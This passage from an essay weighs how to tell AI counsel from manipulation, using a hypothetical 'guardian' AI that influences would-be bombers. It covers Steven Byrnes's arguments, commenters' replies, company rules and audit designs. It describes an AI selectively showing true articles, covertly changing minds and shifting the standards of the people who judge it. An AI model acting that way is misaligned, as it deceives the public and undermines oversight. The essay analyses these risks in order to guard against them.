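All these methods need some account of which influences count. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives the usual one, that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. This account covers lies, but it can miss the selective use of true information. Suppose a guardian has 100 true articles about the bomber's grievance, half of which would calm him and half of which would make him angrier. If it shows him only the calming ones, he can inspect every reason it gives him and will find nothing false.

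Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that no known definition separates good counsel from manipulation in a way that would help in designing the kind of AI he studies, which is hypothetical and modelled partly on the human brain. He declines to comment on language models. He thinks our ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. We call a choice someone's own if its causes seem to stop at that person's will, and manipulated if they seem to lead back to somebody else's. But every choice has earlier causes. An AI that is better at predicting people has less use for this picture, and the distinction between counsel and manipulation depends on it.

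Byrnes then considers technical substitutes. A rule against changing people's goals, or against having a large effect on them, would also prohibit good advice, because true information can change what someone wants. Another approach is to call the AI's influence counsel if it moves a person towards what they would conclude after unlimited time to reflect. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he doubts that the conclusion is well defined and does not know how to train an AI to aim at it. A further problem is that if a guardian decided that every would-be bomber would eventually see his mistake, this standard would count changing his mind as good counsel, whatever method the guardian used.

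Byrnes also points out that people who become good at influencing others use the skill and call it leadership or inspiration. He fears that an AI with a strong goal and a rule against manipulation would do the same, gradually shifting society's standards while classifying each step as helpful advice.

Byrnes objects to indifference for a different reason. To explain something new and difficult, a teacher has to care whether the student understands and keep looking for better explanations. He argues that an AI indifferent to what people end up believing would therefore explain things badly. One commenter answered that an AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully without aiming for any particular conclusion. This seems a good answer for a guardian, which has less need to teach the public than the research assistant Byrnes has in mind. But a guardian would still have to explain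 its evidence to the judge who approves its measures, and it would have the strongest incentive to aim for a particular conclusion in that setting.

### Replies to Byrnes

Harms replied that his penalty was meant to apply to changes in a person's values, not their plans. An AI may tell you that the shop is closed, which changes your plan to go there, but it may not tell you harrowing stories about pigs to change how much you care about them. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his criticism, though he still does not know how to build this distinction into the systems he studies.

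Under this distinction, the guardian could correct the rumour without a penalty, since the 300 people gave up a plan that rested on a false belief. But it could not describe the victims' families to a bomber to make him care about them, though any decent friend would. It may also be impossible to tell whether his hatred of the concert-goers is one of his values or a result of his beliefs about them. Another commenter would let an AI change a person's preferences with their explicit consent, and change their predictions as long as it is honest. Under that rule, the guardian could describe the families if the bomber agreed to listen.

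Another proposal counts an AI's influence as manipulation if it would bring everyone the AI talks with to the same conclusion, and as counsel if different people would reach different conclusions. This test correctly classifies the covert campaign as manipulation, but it also wrongly includes the honest mentor who wants everyone he meets to decide against murder.

Several commenters thought an exact definition of manipulation unnecessary. People could tell the AI not to influence them in ways they would regard as manipulation, and to report borderline cases for them to decide. Courts similarly handle fraud and undue influence without a definition that settles every case. The main objection in the thread was that a very capable system with a goal of its own would look for effective methods that people would not recognize as manipulation.

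The objection is serious for a guardian because the guardian could change the standards of the people who judge it. Designers could reduce this danger by having a panel rule on hundreds of sample cases before switching the system on, then keeping those rulings as a fixed reference. The panel would not foresee every method of influence, but the guardian could not have affected its rulings.

### What AI companies' rules say

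The companies have written rules even though there is no definition yet. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has prohibited them from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. This includes steering by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis, so the rule would cover the 100 articles.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude influence people through evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It prohibits techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It adds, as a rule of thumb, that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This test is close to asking whether a method would still work if the person knew about it.

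In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the list of dangerous capabilities in its Frontier Safety Framework, which requires extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of any of them. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list that April, saying it would deal with the risk through the Model Spec and its rules for customers.

Such rules can have some effect. Costello and colleagues found that one OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. But the companies wrote these rules for assistants that talk to users, and a guardian would test them in other ways. For example, it is less clear how a ban on pursuing an agenda "of its own" applies when a government has supplied the agenda. The EU's ban on manipulative AI does not fill the gap, because it applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

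### Restricting the guardian's means

Designers who cannot specify what a guardian should want can still restrict what it is able to do, just as a government can restrict explosives without changing anyone's motives. A system that only screens DNA orders needs no information about customers' politics and no way to send messages to the public. It could still affect what people want indirectly, for instance by angering scientists whose orders it blocks, but it would have few ways to do so on purpose.

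Byrnes is sceptical of a related idea, which is to build an AI that is brilliant at engineering but hopeless at dealing with people. He expects a sufficiently capable system to find a way round the gap in its abilities. This is more worrying for one general system with access to everything than for a dozen narrow ones. But a narrow system protects against fewer kinds of attack; a DNA screener, for example, cannot stop one that uses no DNA.

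Somebody would also have to check that the guardian was not changing minds. One way is to switch it on first in regions chosen by lottery, then compare opinions there with opinions elsewhere. A survey would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1-point shift in answers to a yes-or-no question, which is expensive but feasible. But no national survey would detect a campaign aimed only at the 1,000 would-be bombers, because they are too few. To find that, auditors would need a complete record of what the guardian sent to whom, kept somewhere the guardian could not edit it.
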